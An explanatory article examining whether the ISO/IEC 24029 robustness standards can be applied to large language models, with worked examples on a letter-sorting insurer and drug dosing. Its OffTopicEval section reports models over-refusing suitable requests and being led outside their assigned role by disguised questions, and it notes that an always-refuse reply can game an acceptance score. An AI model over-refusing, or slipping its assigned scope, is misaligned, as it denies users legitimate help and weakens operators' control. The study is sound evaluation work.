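# Can neural network robustness standards apply to large language models and other generative models?

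## What do robustness standards for neural networks require?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its robustness is its ability to keep working well when conditions change, such as when there is rain on a camera lens, a speaker has an unfamiliar accent, or somebody has altered an input to cause a mistake. Manufacturers who put neural networks into cars or medical devices need an agreed way to show that the networks are robust. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have written the ISO/IEC 24029 series for this purpose. Most of its examples concern networks that pick one label from a fixed list or output a single number. The series' title also covers large language models, which write text, and image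 generators, because they are neural networks too.

### The three parts and their status

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks: Overview* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods and sets no requirements. It sorts the methods into statistical ones, which measure performance on test data; formal ones, which prove a mathematical property; and empirical ones, such as field trials, which rely partly on expert judgement.

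Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), is a full International Standard. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A developer who claims to follow the standard has to meet every requirement, but making that claim is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Part 3, ISO/IEC's draft *Methodology for the use of statistical methods*, is dated 8 December 2025. BSI, the British standards body, issued it as a draft on 2 February 2026. ISO's catalogue lists it as under development at stage 40.60 (close of voting), which it reached on 28 April 2026 according to the Serbian standards body. Its wording can therefore still change, and its requirements are not yet binding.

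### Robustness, domain and four properties

In Part 1, ISO/IEC defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". No system does that, so testing starts with a narrower goal. In the Part 1 workflow, the tester states the goal and the metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and then decides whether the system has met the goal. If it has not, the tester goes back to an earlier step. ISO/IEC gives robustness to inputs unlike the training data as an example of a goal that is too loose to test, because the same network could meet it completely or fail it completely depending on which inputs the tester chose.

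A robustness goal needs a domain to be definite. In Part 2, ISO/IEC defines the domain as the set of possible inputs to the network, described by attributes of the environment. For a face detector, the attributes might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and a limit on the camera angle. ISO/IEC requires the developer to define the attributes clearly and recommends that they have bounds in the robustness specification. The domain of a language task has no natural bound because, as ISO/IEC notes, there are infinitely many valid English sentences, so the developer has to set one, such as a maximum sentence length.

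Part 2 then sets out four properties that a developer can check over a domain.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A developer who uses it as a criterion must state the domain, the space of possible outputs and the expected property. The criterion depends on knowing beforehand what the output should be, so ISO/IEC recommends it for decisions such as classification and identification and advises against it for chaotic systems.

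Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes, and the developer shall set thresholds for it. It suits networks that output a number. A developer might require, say, that an estimate of distance move by no more than half a metre when the brightness of the image changes by a tenth. (A note to the definition describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when a change is informative, which contradicts the definition and looks like an editing slip.)

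Relevance concerns whether a network bases its output on the right inputs. The developer ranks the inputs by their influence on the output and checks the ranking against what an expert would expect. For example, a network that identifies a vehicle should rely on the wheels, not the background. Experts may disagree about which rankings are acceptable, so ISO/IEC suggests deciding in advance how to resolve disputes, perhaps by a vote.

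Reachability applies when a network controls something over many steps. The developer specifies states that the system must avoid or attain, builds a model of the environment, and checks whether the system can reach them. ISO/IEC's example is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft.

Stability and robustness are easy to confuse, and Part 1 warns that a robust system can be unstable and a stable one can fail to be robust. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs in clear weather and gets 940 right. In fog it again gets 940 right, but it fails on 60 photographs it had labelled correctly and succeeds on the 60 it had missed. Its performance is the same, but 120 of its labels have changed. A classifier that labels everything "car" is perfectly stable because its labels never change, but it is useless.

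### The local property as a formula

Robustness properties can be local or global. A local property concerns the neighbourhood of one sample input. ISO/IEC gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "car". The property holds if the network gives the same label whenever the photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees. A global property has to hold over all possible inputs.

The usual local property replaces rotation with distance. Let x be the original image, F(x) the label that the network gives it, and ε (epsilon) a small number that the tester chooses. The network is locally robust at x if

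for every x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

The definition requires every input within distance ε of x to get the same label as x. The set of these inputs is the epsilon-ball around x. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) gives the same definition with δ in place of ε. A common measure of distance is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

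A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. If ε is two steps on that scale, each number can take up to five values, and the ball can contain 5 to the power of 150,528 images, a number with more than 105,000 digits. A proof can cover all of these images at once, whereas no test suite can try them all.

A simple classifier shows how such a proof works. Suppose it rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, then calculates the lead of "car" over "aeroplane" as a weighted sum of those values plus a constant. For the photograph x, the lead is 0.6, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 20. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the lead cannot fall by more than 20ε. At ε = 0.02, the lead stays at 0.2 or above, so every image in the ball keeps the label "car" and the property holds. At ε = 0.04,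 shifting every pixel value by ε in the direction that reduces the lead brings it down to −0.2. The resulting image is a counterexample, provided that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

Real networks stack many layers with non-linear steps between them, which quickly makes the exact worst case impractical to compute. Some tools compute a pessimistic bound instead. If that bound puts the lead at −0.1 when the true worst case is +0.1, the tool can neither prove the property nor produce an image that breaks it. Formal methods, as ISO/IEC describes them in Part 2, can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

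A local guarantee covers only one photograph and its neighbours. Global guarantees would be better, but Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition of them. The obvious definition requires local robustness at every point, which no useful classifier can achieve. A picture of a car can be changed into a picture of an aeroplane in steps smaller than ε, so if no step may change the label, both pictures must have the same label. One fix that Wang and colleagues describe gives the classifier an additional output, a refusal to predict, which it uses in a strip between any two regions with different labels.

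### Drops in performance and failed tests

Statistical methods can be applied more widely than methods that prove robustness, but they do not provide proof. Under ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft, the organisation first documents the intended domain and states whether it is assessing robustness inside or outside it. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Its domain includes background noise and English loanwords but not Austrian German. Testing it on Austrian German informs users about the consequences of using the system in Austria, without implying that the developer designed it for use there.

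Of the draft's several measures, two matter most. One is the drop in performance, which the tester finds by running the same assessment under expected and unexpected conditions and taking the difference. If a classifier labels 94% of clear-weather images correctly and 89% of foggy ones, the drop is 5 percentage points. The organisation must set a threshold before the assessment. If it chose 3 points, the classifier fails.

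The other is the share of failed tests. The tester writes a test for one perturbation (a specified change to an input), applies it to many inputs and counts the failures. Several of the draft's examples already concern text and come from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. The tester swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to the end of a social media post, and checks whether the output changes. For a program that classifies the sentiment of a text, the tester can append a positive phrase and check that the score for "positive" does not fall by more than a set amount. These tests compare one output with another, so nobody has to supply the right answers, but a program that is wrong both before and after the change can pass.

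In both cases, the system counts as robust for the property in question if the measured figure is below the threshold. This rule doesn't account for chance. For example, if the threshold is 1% and the system fails 8 of 1,000 tests, it passes at 0.8%, although its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.6%. In Part 1, ISO/IEC included an appropriate statistical test among the criteria for a decision, and a careful assessor would still run one.

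ISO/IEC does not supply the thresholds either. Each organisation sets them according to the task, domain, use case and existing good practice, and must justify its choice in writing. The draft therefore prescribes a procedure for the whole life of the system rather than a level of robustness. Testers must assess perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, the operator must regularly collect representative data and check the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

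For deliberate attacks, the draft again limits perturbations to something close to an epsilon-ball. The tester sets a maximum perturbation, uses an algorithm to search within that limit for inputs that cause errors, and reports the misclassification rate. The search can miss such inputs, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

### Four questions to ask of any robustness claim

Epsilon-balls, fog and Austrian German have a common structure, which the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) set out in *Beyond generalization*. They argue that "robust" is incomplete as a description of a single thing. A usable claim has to specify what must stay stable (they call it the target), under which changes (changes to what they call the modifier), in which domain and within what tolerance. The target T is then robust to the modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

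d(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α,

where d measures how far the target has moved and α is the tolerance. Hornischer (2026) cites the scheme as a unified analysis of the term. Applied to the examples above, it gives the following.

| Question | One photograph of a car | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay stable? | The label | The share of correct labels |
| Under which changes? | Changes to pixel values | Changes in the weather |
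| In which domain? | At most ε per pixel value | The kinds of fog in the test data |
| Within what tolerance? | No change at all | A drop of less than 3 points |

Freiesleben and Grote use "domain" to mean the range of changes under consideration, whereas ISO/IEC uses it to mean the set of inputs for which the system was specified. From here on, "domain" has the ISO/IEC meaning.

The scheme also shows that the ISO definition specifies only a target, which is performance. The changes, their range and the tolerance have to come from the application. For example, Freiesleben and Grote say that a model that supports clinical decisions should have a much lower tolerance than one that identifies emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

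### How language models and image generators produce output

A language model starts from a prompt, the text that a user or another program gives it. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that weigh how different parts of the input influence one another. ISO/IEC includes transformers in Part 2 and describes how they generate output one piece at a time, each depending on the pieces before it.

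The program converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks the next token by sampling, which means choosing at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. For three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. The draws come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same draws if the software and hardware behave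 identically.

Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, using example conversations and ratings of its answers to make it follow instructions. They train it to refuse in much the same way, by rewarding refusals when a prompt asks for something prohibited, such as help with building a weapon. This training makes a prohibited answer less likely but not impossible. Companies that adapt a finished model to their own documents or customers often fine-tune it again.

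Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise generated from a seed and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps, while the prompt steers the estimates. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so a user who enters the prompt "a red car in the rain" twice without fixing the seed will get two different cars without perturbing the input.

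## Do the standards' clauses fit a text generator?

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers language models in principle, but it is less clear whether a tester could apply its clauses to a general-purpose chat model. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the series treats neural networks as if they were all alike and leaves generative and general-purpose models "largely uncovered". Their paper dates from November 2025 and the draft of Part 3 from December, so they could not consider the draft's material on text. ISO/IEC has since registered Part 3 as a final draft awaiting formal approval, and some of the December wording may have changed.

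### A length limit does not make a useful domain

In Part 2, ISO/IEC calls a domain bounded if it contains a finite number of objects. Colour photographs with n pixels form a bounded domain, with at most 256^(3n) members. Valid English sentences form an unbounded domain, although a developer can still describe it by a maximum length.

Every chat model comes with a limit of this kind. Its context length is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and its vocabulary is a fixed list, so the set of possible inputs is finite. On a literal reading, the domain is therefore bounded, but this is little help to a tester. Suppose that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the prompt is exactly 20 tokens long, or about 15 words. The number of possible prompts is

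50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10⁸⁵ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but if 50 tokens make sense at each position, about 10³⁴ prompts remain. For a context length of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs has more than 600,000 digits.

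However, size alone does not rule out the standards' method. There are far more possible photographs of 224 by 224 pixels than 20-token prompts, and the number of photographs has more than 362,000 digits. Formal methods can still work on photographs because a tester can describe a useful group of them with a single distance, ε, and expect the same label throughout the group. Tokens have no comparable order. Token 4,812 in the vocabulary might be "refund" and token 4,813 "violin", so a small numerical step can change the subject completely. A tester also cannot infer from a length limit what the model should do with the texts that fall within it.

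### The missing boundary of intended use

In Part 2, ISO/IEC recommends a domain specification sufficient for the system to carry out "one or more given tasks as intended", and training data that represent the data expected in use. To follow either recommendation, somebody must first have decided what the system is for. The developer of a chat model has left that open, and users ask the same model for wedding speeches, tax advice and computer code.

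Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers this the central obstacle. She borrows the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in bad weather. General-purpose models have no such defined conditions, and Khlaaf argues that the number of applications makes their evaluation "intractable". She compares them with aircraft, which aviation authorities certify by checking a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements. The authorities have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. She therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Her position paper includes no experiments, and its examples are models such as GPT-3.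 But her argument depends on the lack of defined operating conditions rather than on any weakness of those models, and more capable models have more uses to assess.

A comparison by Tamponi and colleagues shows that the tests a model needs depend on its use. It covers two medical image classifiers of the same general type, one for kidney cancer in tissue slides and the other for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Researchers tested the first with six kinds of deliberate attack. Those who studied the second trained it on images from a hospital in China and checked whether it still worked on images from the United States. If two such similar tools need different tests, no single set of tests will be enough for a model with thousands of uses.

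A developer could define the domain as "any English text of up to 128,000 tokens", which arguably meets the requirement for clearly defined attributes. But Part 3's distinction between robustness inside and outside the domain would then mean little, because almost no English text would lie outside. The developer would also have to justify a threshold based on the task and use case, as ISO/IEC requires, and no single threshold suits both writing wedding speeches and recommending drug doses. The lack of a meaningful boundary is therefore a more serious gap than the number of inputs. Another gap is that several clauses depend on the form of the output.

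### Expected outputs, regularity and comparisons

To use a stability criterion, a tester has to know the expected output, which is easy for the question "What is the capital of Peru?" ISO/IEC also lets developers get the expected output from a simulation or a solver, which would cover arithmetic and code that a program can run and check. The criterion does not fit a request for a wedding toast, because thousands of answers would be acceptable.

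ISO/IEC also recommends stability for domains whose expected behaviour has "some regularity properties". It does not define the phrase, but a natural reading is that similar inputs should have similar outputs. This often fails for language, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the output should change. "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Is it safe to take ibuprofen without warfarin?" differ by one word but need different answers. A patient could also ask the first question in completely different words and would need the same answer.

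In a draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC (2022) wrote that stability "should only be used" on domains with some regularity. The published standard softens this advice by omitting "only". Both versions allow developers to use stability to compare networks when regularity is hard to establish, which might seem to cover chat models.

A comparison of networks is fair only if they perform the same task and the tester applies the robustness criterion to the same domain and for the same objective. Two chat models have no common task in this sense until the tester chooses one. For example, a tester could compare how consistently they translate medical leaflets that contain typing errors. A claim that one model is simply "more robust" would not meet these conditions.

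Sensitivity and relevance are similarly hard to apply. A sensitivity threshold requires a measure of how much the output has changed. This is easy if the model reads the total from an invoice, but there is no natural measure of the distance between two paragraphs of advice. The tester could use a similarity score but would have to justify both the score and its cut-off. For relevance, a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token reply would require 300 rankings of at least 1,000 tokens each. In Part 3, ISO/IEC adds that such an analysis is valid for only one input at a time and can be difficult to generalise when the domain has many dimensions.

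### Sampling from a very large set of outputs

A developer needs a model of the system's environment to check reachability. A chat model's environment is largely the user, and nobody has a reliable model of what a user will type next.

In Part 3, ISO/IEC lets testers estimate reachability from a sample of output sequences, but advises this only when the output space is "small enough" and the sample is large enough for proper coverage. The advice is mainly about agents that act over time, but a text generator also produces a sequence, one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token reply has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions, so no sample can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

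Sampling can still estimate how often something goes wrong, because its accuracy depends on the number of samples, not the number of possible replies. If a tester draws 3,000 independent replies to typical prompts and finds no prohibited ones, the true rate for such prompts is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But the tester would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in a million replies, and a service producing ten million replies a day would show that fault about ten times daily. ISO/IEC's concern about missed sequences therefore applies to text generators too.

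Another measure suggested in the ISO/IEC draft, Shannon entropy, could mislead someone testing a text generator. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads probability over its possible outputs, and the draft associates low entropy with greater robustness. This is reasonable for a classifier, where an even spread suggests doubt about the label. But a text generator's entropy may be high only because several words would continue the sentence equally well.

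### The case for applying the standards

Despite these difficulties, some of the series can still apply to text. Both parts name text as a kind of input, and Part 2 covers methods for verifying transformers. Part 2 also gives the words in a sentence as an example of a non-numerical attribute, and describes attributes as a means of generating new inputs from existing ones. A tester who replaces a word with a synonym generates a new input in this way. Part 2's list of robustness properties is not exhaustive, so a tester could add one for text, such as "the advice stays the same when the question contains typing errors".

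Part 3 is even more flexible. Formal methods require a detailed specification of how the system should respond to a perturbation, but ISO/IEC notes that the data can convey these expectations implicitly in a statistical assessment. For example, a tester could collect 5,000 questions with approved answers and make a second version of each question with typing errors. ISO/IEC calls two such inputs a minimal pair if they differ only in the respect under test. The tester needs only a way to judge the answers to these questions, not a general rule for what makes a good answer.

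Even with this flexibility, the organisation has to define and document the intended domain, and the unaltered questions have to represent it. Last month's chat logs would show only what people asked that month, and the mix of questions could change, for example when a school term starts. ISO/IEC treats a change in the mix of inputs as a robustness concern, and gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers that receives 80% male speech.

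The CheckList tests in Part 3 also need some adaptation. A chat model that samples its tokens may word its replies to the same prompt differently, so the tester would have to compare something other than the wording, such as whether both replies are correct. Measuring the drop in performance is easier, although the result applies only to the kind of task in the test set. ISO/IEC refers to a separate document, ISO/IEC 23282, for suitable metrics on language tasks. The December draft still listed that document as a work item rather than a published standard.

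Old test questions may also fail to meet ISO/IEC's recommendation that the content of test sets be independent of the training data as far as is reasonably practical. Developers train chat models on a large part of the public web, where many well-known test sets are available, and an outside tester usually cannot check whether the training data included the questions.

### The same model in an open chat and in an insurer's post room

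Suppose an insurer uses a general-purpose chat model only to sort incoming letters. The model assigns each letter to one of six categories: new claim, complaint, cancellation, change of address, payment query or other. The insurer can now describe the domain as scanned letters from policyholders, in English, at most two pages long, with no more than two wrong characters per hundred. The insurer's software reads the model's scores for the six labels and picks the label with the highest score, instead of letting the model write freely. There are now six possible outputs instead of about 10⁹⁴, and the output is not drawn at random.

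Staff label 2,000 recent letters by hand, and the tester adds scanning errors to a copy of each. The model labels 1,900 of the original letters correctly (95%) and 1,860 of the altered ones (93%). The drop of 2 percentage points is below the 3-point threshold that the insurer set and justified beforehand, so the model passes. Its label changes for 80 letters (4%), with 60 going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The model would also pass a test on changed labels if the insurer allowed changes in up to 5% of letters.

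The conditions that were hard to meet with the open chat model now hold. The staff know the correct label, and a few scanning errors should not change it. A rival model can do the same task on the same letters, which are unlikely to be on the public web. The draft's measure for deliberate attacks, the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, also becomes usable because this model, unlike an open chat model, assigns classes. The insurer can limit an attacker to, say, ten changed characters per letter and count the wrong labels. The tester would need a different search method, though, because the two best-known algorithms that ISO/IEC lists make small changes to numerical inputs, and a word cannot change by a small amount in the same way.

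Stability still cannot be shown over the whole domain. ISO/IEC says in Part 2 that a stability criterion establishes a property throughout a domain and "not just for a specific set of examples". The 2,000 letters are a set of examples, and there are far more than 10⁹⁴ possible two-page letters.

The insurer made the clauses fit without changing the model's weights, by defining a use and having its software restrict the output. Many companies try to confine a model with a simpler method, a system prompt, which is a set of instructions given to the model before the user's messages. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on 20 models with publicly available weights. They gave each model system prompts for 21 narrow jobs. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not do, with examples and a standard reply for requests outside its role. They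 then sent the models requests that suited the job, unrelated general-knowledge questions, and the same unrelated questions rewritten to look like part of the job.

The English results for three of the larger models were as follows.

| Model | Suitable requests accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised unrelated questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% |
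| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% |

Mistral refused more of the disguised questions than the other models did, but it also refused more than a quarter of the suitable requests. The questions were harmless, so the results measure how well the models stayed within their assigned tasks, not how dangerous they were. Lei and colleagues improved the refusal rates by changing the prompts, and newer models may do better. Still, writing a domain into a system prompt does not guarantee that the model will stay within it. An assessment under ISO/IEC's Part 3 can include such results, because it may cover how well a system detects inputs from outside its domain, for example so that it can hand over to a person.

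The domain can also be defined by what a model may write. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, divide all possible texts into a target domain, such as answers to health questions, and everything else. Outside the target domain, they define a forbidden set of replies that would pose a risk, which excludes harmless nonsense. Nobody can list every forbidden reply, so they use a finite sample. To represent the target domain, they train a small model only on suitable texts. Their system rejects a reply if the general model gives it a much higher probability than the small model does, after adjusting for length. Here too, the domain is defined by data instead of a written description. Emde and colleagues add that a company legally required to verify its model will find this "challenging, if not impossible" unless the model is restricted to a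 domain.

A defined use is not enough if the output is still free text. Suppose the insurer also asks the model to write replies to the letters. The purpose is still clear, and scanning errors are still the relevant perturbation. But staff can no longer supply a single correct output for each letter, and the number of possible replies is again astronomically large. The insurer would have to decide which differences between two replies matter before it could count a failure.

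In the table below, "after narrowing" means a tester can apply the clause once somebody has chosen a task and, if necessary, restricted the form of the output.

| Clause | Content | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 2, 5.1 | Testers may use properties that are not on the list | Fits | A tester can define properties for text |
| Part 2, 6.1.1.5 | Transformers are among the networks covered | Fits | Nearly all chat models are transformers |
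| Part 3, 6.1 | Data may convey the expected behaviour | Fits | Approved answers can replace a general rule |
| Part 2, 5.2; Part 3, 6.1 | The developer defines and documents the domain | After narrowing | A length limit does not describe an intended use |
| Part 2, 5.3.1 | Expected behaviour is regular | After narrowing | One word can reverse an answer, but a few scanning errors should not change a label |
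| Part 2, 5.3.2 | The expected output is known | After narrowing | Staff can label letters, but a wedding toast has no single correct version |
| Part 2, 5.3.2 | Compared networks perform the same task | After narrowing | Chat models share a task only when the tester picks one |
| Part 2, 5.4 | Changes in the output stay below a threshold | After narrowing | Numbers have a natural distance and paragraphs do not |
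| Part 3, 7.2 | The drop in performance stays below a threshold | After narrowing | The task needs a metric |
| Part 3, 7.3 | The share of failed tests stays below a threshold | After narrowing | The wording of free text can change without a failure |
| Part 3, 6.3.5 | Testers sample output sequences only from a small output space | After narrowing | Six labels are few enough, but free text has too many versions |
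| Part 2, 5.3.2 | Stability holds throughout the domain | Fails | Tests cover only examples, even for the letter sorter |
| Part 2, 5.6 | The developer models the environment to check reachability | Fails | Nobody can reliably model a user's next message, and the letter sorter takes only one step |

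## What is robust behaviour when many answers are acceptable?

In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC defines stability in terms of "invariant output". The insurer's letter sorter can produce such output, but a model that writes the insurer's replies will often word them differently even when nothing is wrong. A robustness criterion for free text has to allow these differences in wording without also allowing errors.

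Suppose a hospital's protocol for a hypothetical drug sets a single dose of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. A nurse asks a chat model with access to the protocol how much to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The right amount is 15 × 20 = 300 mg. "Give 300 mg", "a single dose of 0.3 g" and a longer reply that shows the calculation are all good answers. "Give 3,000 mg" is a tenfold overdose, although it differs from the first answer by only a comma and a zero.

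### Outputs with the same meaning

The simplest replacement for "the same output" is "an output with the same meaning". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question. By this test, "300 mg" and "0.3 g" match, and neither matches "3,000 mg".

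Equivalence is too strict a robustness criterion for some good answers. "300 mg, at most four times a day" entails "300 mg", but "300 mg" does not entail the longer reply, so the two are not equivalent even if the protocol supports both. Two good wedding toasts would also rarely be equivalent.

Equivalence is also too lenient a test. A model that gives the same wrong answer, "3,000 mg", to every wording of the question passes every comparison. The test also fails when a change to the question should change the answer. If the nurse types "20 lb" instead of "20 kg", the child weighs about 9 kg and needs about 136 mg. A model that still answers "300 mg" passes, but it recommends more than twice the right dose. Equivalence is therefore useful only when the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, and only alongside a separate check that the answer is right.

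### Outputs in an acceptable set

The acceptable-output set for a prompt contains every output that counts as correct or permitted. Nobody can list them all, but the hospital can write rules for deciding whether a reply belongs to the set. For the dose question, a reply might have to give an amount within 5% of 300 mg, contain no conflicting amount, and recommend no more doses per day than the protocol allows.

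A model that samples its output may give an acceptable reply on one occasion and an unacceptable one on the next, so the criterion needs a probability. Let V(x) be the set of permitted variants of a prompt x, including x itself. Let Y be the sampled reply and A(x′) the acceptable-output set for the variant x′. The model is robust at x if

for every x′ in V(x): P(Y ∈ A(x′) | x′) ≥ 1 − δ.

The chance of an acceptable reply must be at least 1 − δ for every permitted variant the user might type, which is 99% when δ = 0.01. The closest rule in ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft requires the estimated probability that the network violates a robustness property to be below a threshold called the critical probability.

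The formula handles both cases where equivalence doesn't work. A model that always answers "3,000 mg" has zero probability of giving an acceptable answer, so it fails. If the hospital includes the version in pounds among the permitted variants, that version has its own acceptable set, centred on 136 mg, so a model that repeats "300 mg" also fails.

The words "for every" also make the requirement stricter than one based on the average. Suppose the model answers acceptably every time for 19 of 20 permitted wordings, but only 80% of the time for the last. The average is 99%, which would meet a threshold on the average, but a nurse who uses the last wording gets an unacceptable answer one time in five.

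Testing this strictly requires many replies. If 300 independent replies to one wording contain no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that wording is below about 1%. To have the same confidence in all 20 wordings together, the tester needs about 600 replies without a failure for each, or 12,000 in total. If V(x) contains more wordings than anyone can try, the tests cover only the sampled ones.

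The hospital also has to decide how to treat different kinds of failure. A reply that leaves out the unit is unacceptable, but a tenfold overdose is much worse. A second limit could allow at most one overdose in 10,000 replies, although the hospital would need about 30,000 replies without an overdose to show that the model meets it. The hospital needs a rule for refusals too. If "Please ask a pharmacist" always counts as acceptable, a model that always gives this reply scores 100%, like the classifier that labels every picture "car".

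### Relations between outputs

Writing rules for every question takes time and expertise. Metamorphic testing reduces this work by checking how the outputs for related inputs compare. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication. For two inputs, it is

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

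where f(x) is the model's output for x. If the inputs are related in the first way, the outputs must be related in the second. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two outputs must mean the same thing.

Other relations require the output to change. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, including some in which the tester adds a negation or replaces "before" with "after" and expects a different answer. For the dose question, doubling the child's weight should double the dose if the protocol sets no maximum. A tester can check this without knowing how many milligrams per kilogram the protocol specifies.

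As with the CheckList tests, two wrong answers can pass. A model that answers "3,000 mg" for 20 kg and "6,000 mg" for 40 kg passes because it doubled the dose, even though both doses are wrong. Cho and colleagues measured how often something similar happens. They applied 36 of their relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in about 561,000 tests, using questions with known answers. On average, 18% of the tests failed. In about 27% of all tests, the relation held although the original answer was wrong. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which suggests an error in the second answer that an ordinary test of the first would have missed. All three models date from before 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but even with better models, a relation cannot detect two wrong answers that satisfy it.

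Failures of a relation can also be false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined 967 of them by hand and judged 62% to be genuine. In some of the others, the program that altered the input had changed it too much, for example by misspelling "capital" as "apitpul". In others, the software that compared the outputs had treated two equivalent answers as different. If 62% of failures are genuine, a measured failure rate of 8% corresponds to a real one of about 5%, so false alarms could put a system over a 6% threshold for failed tests.

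The relation with the highest failure rate, 80%, required the model's answer to change. The tester swapped two names in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and the model had to give the opposite relationship. Cho and colleagues caution that questions about relationships often have several right answers, and that their comparison may have counted some of these as failures.

A genuine failure in a language model doesn't show the developer what to repair. A failing test in ordinary software points to a particular piece of code, but according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the cause of a model's failure may lie somewhere among billions of parameters.

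### Similar distributions of outputs

The fourth option is to compare all the replies that the model might give to the original prompt with all those it might give to the variant. The tester first groups the replies by meaning. If p_c is the probability that a reply to the original prompt falls in group c, and q_c is the same probability for the variant, one common measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

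D = ½ Σ_c |p_c − q_c|.

D runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no group in common. Suppose the model answers "300 mg" 99% of the time and "3,000 mg" 1% of the time, and rewording the question changes these figures to 94% and 6%. Then D = ½ (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05.

The probability of any set of groups can differ between the two prompts by at most D, so the distance can be used with the acceptable-output formula. If 99% of replies to the original prompt are acceptable, D is at most 0.005, and the two prompts have the same acceptable set, then at least 98.5% of replies to the variant are acceptable. A tester could therefore establish correctness once, for the original prompt, and then check only the distance for each variant.

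Without that first check, a small distance proves little, because a model that always answers "3,000 mg" has a distance of zero. A large distance can be harmless if the tester compares exact texts rather than meanings. For example, a curt question may get curt replies and a polite one longer replies, so the two sets of texts might not overlap even if every reply recommends 300 mg.

The tester also has to estimate D from samples, which vary by chance. If one batch of ten replies contains one overdose and another contains three, the estimated distance is 0.2. This can easily happen when both batches come from the same prompt.

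### Output variation when the prompt stays the same

Differences between replies to the same prompt (output variation) are normal when a model samples its tokens. Setting the temperature to zero should remove them, but in practice it often doesn't.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times per set, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The results for GPT-4o, with a few worked examples in the prompt, were as follows.

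| Questions | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in every run | Right in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| European history | 9% | 81% | 72% | 89% |
| Accounting | 5% | 67% | 58% | 89% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50% | 44% | 88% |

The first two columns of figures show why identical text is the wrong criterion. GPT-4o almost never changed its answer about directions, but it changed the wording more than half the time. The mathematics results are more troubling, because the model was right in some runs and wrong in others on 44% of the questions. Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs tended to vary more, which is a concern for free text.

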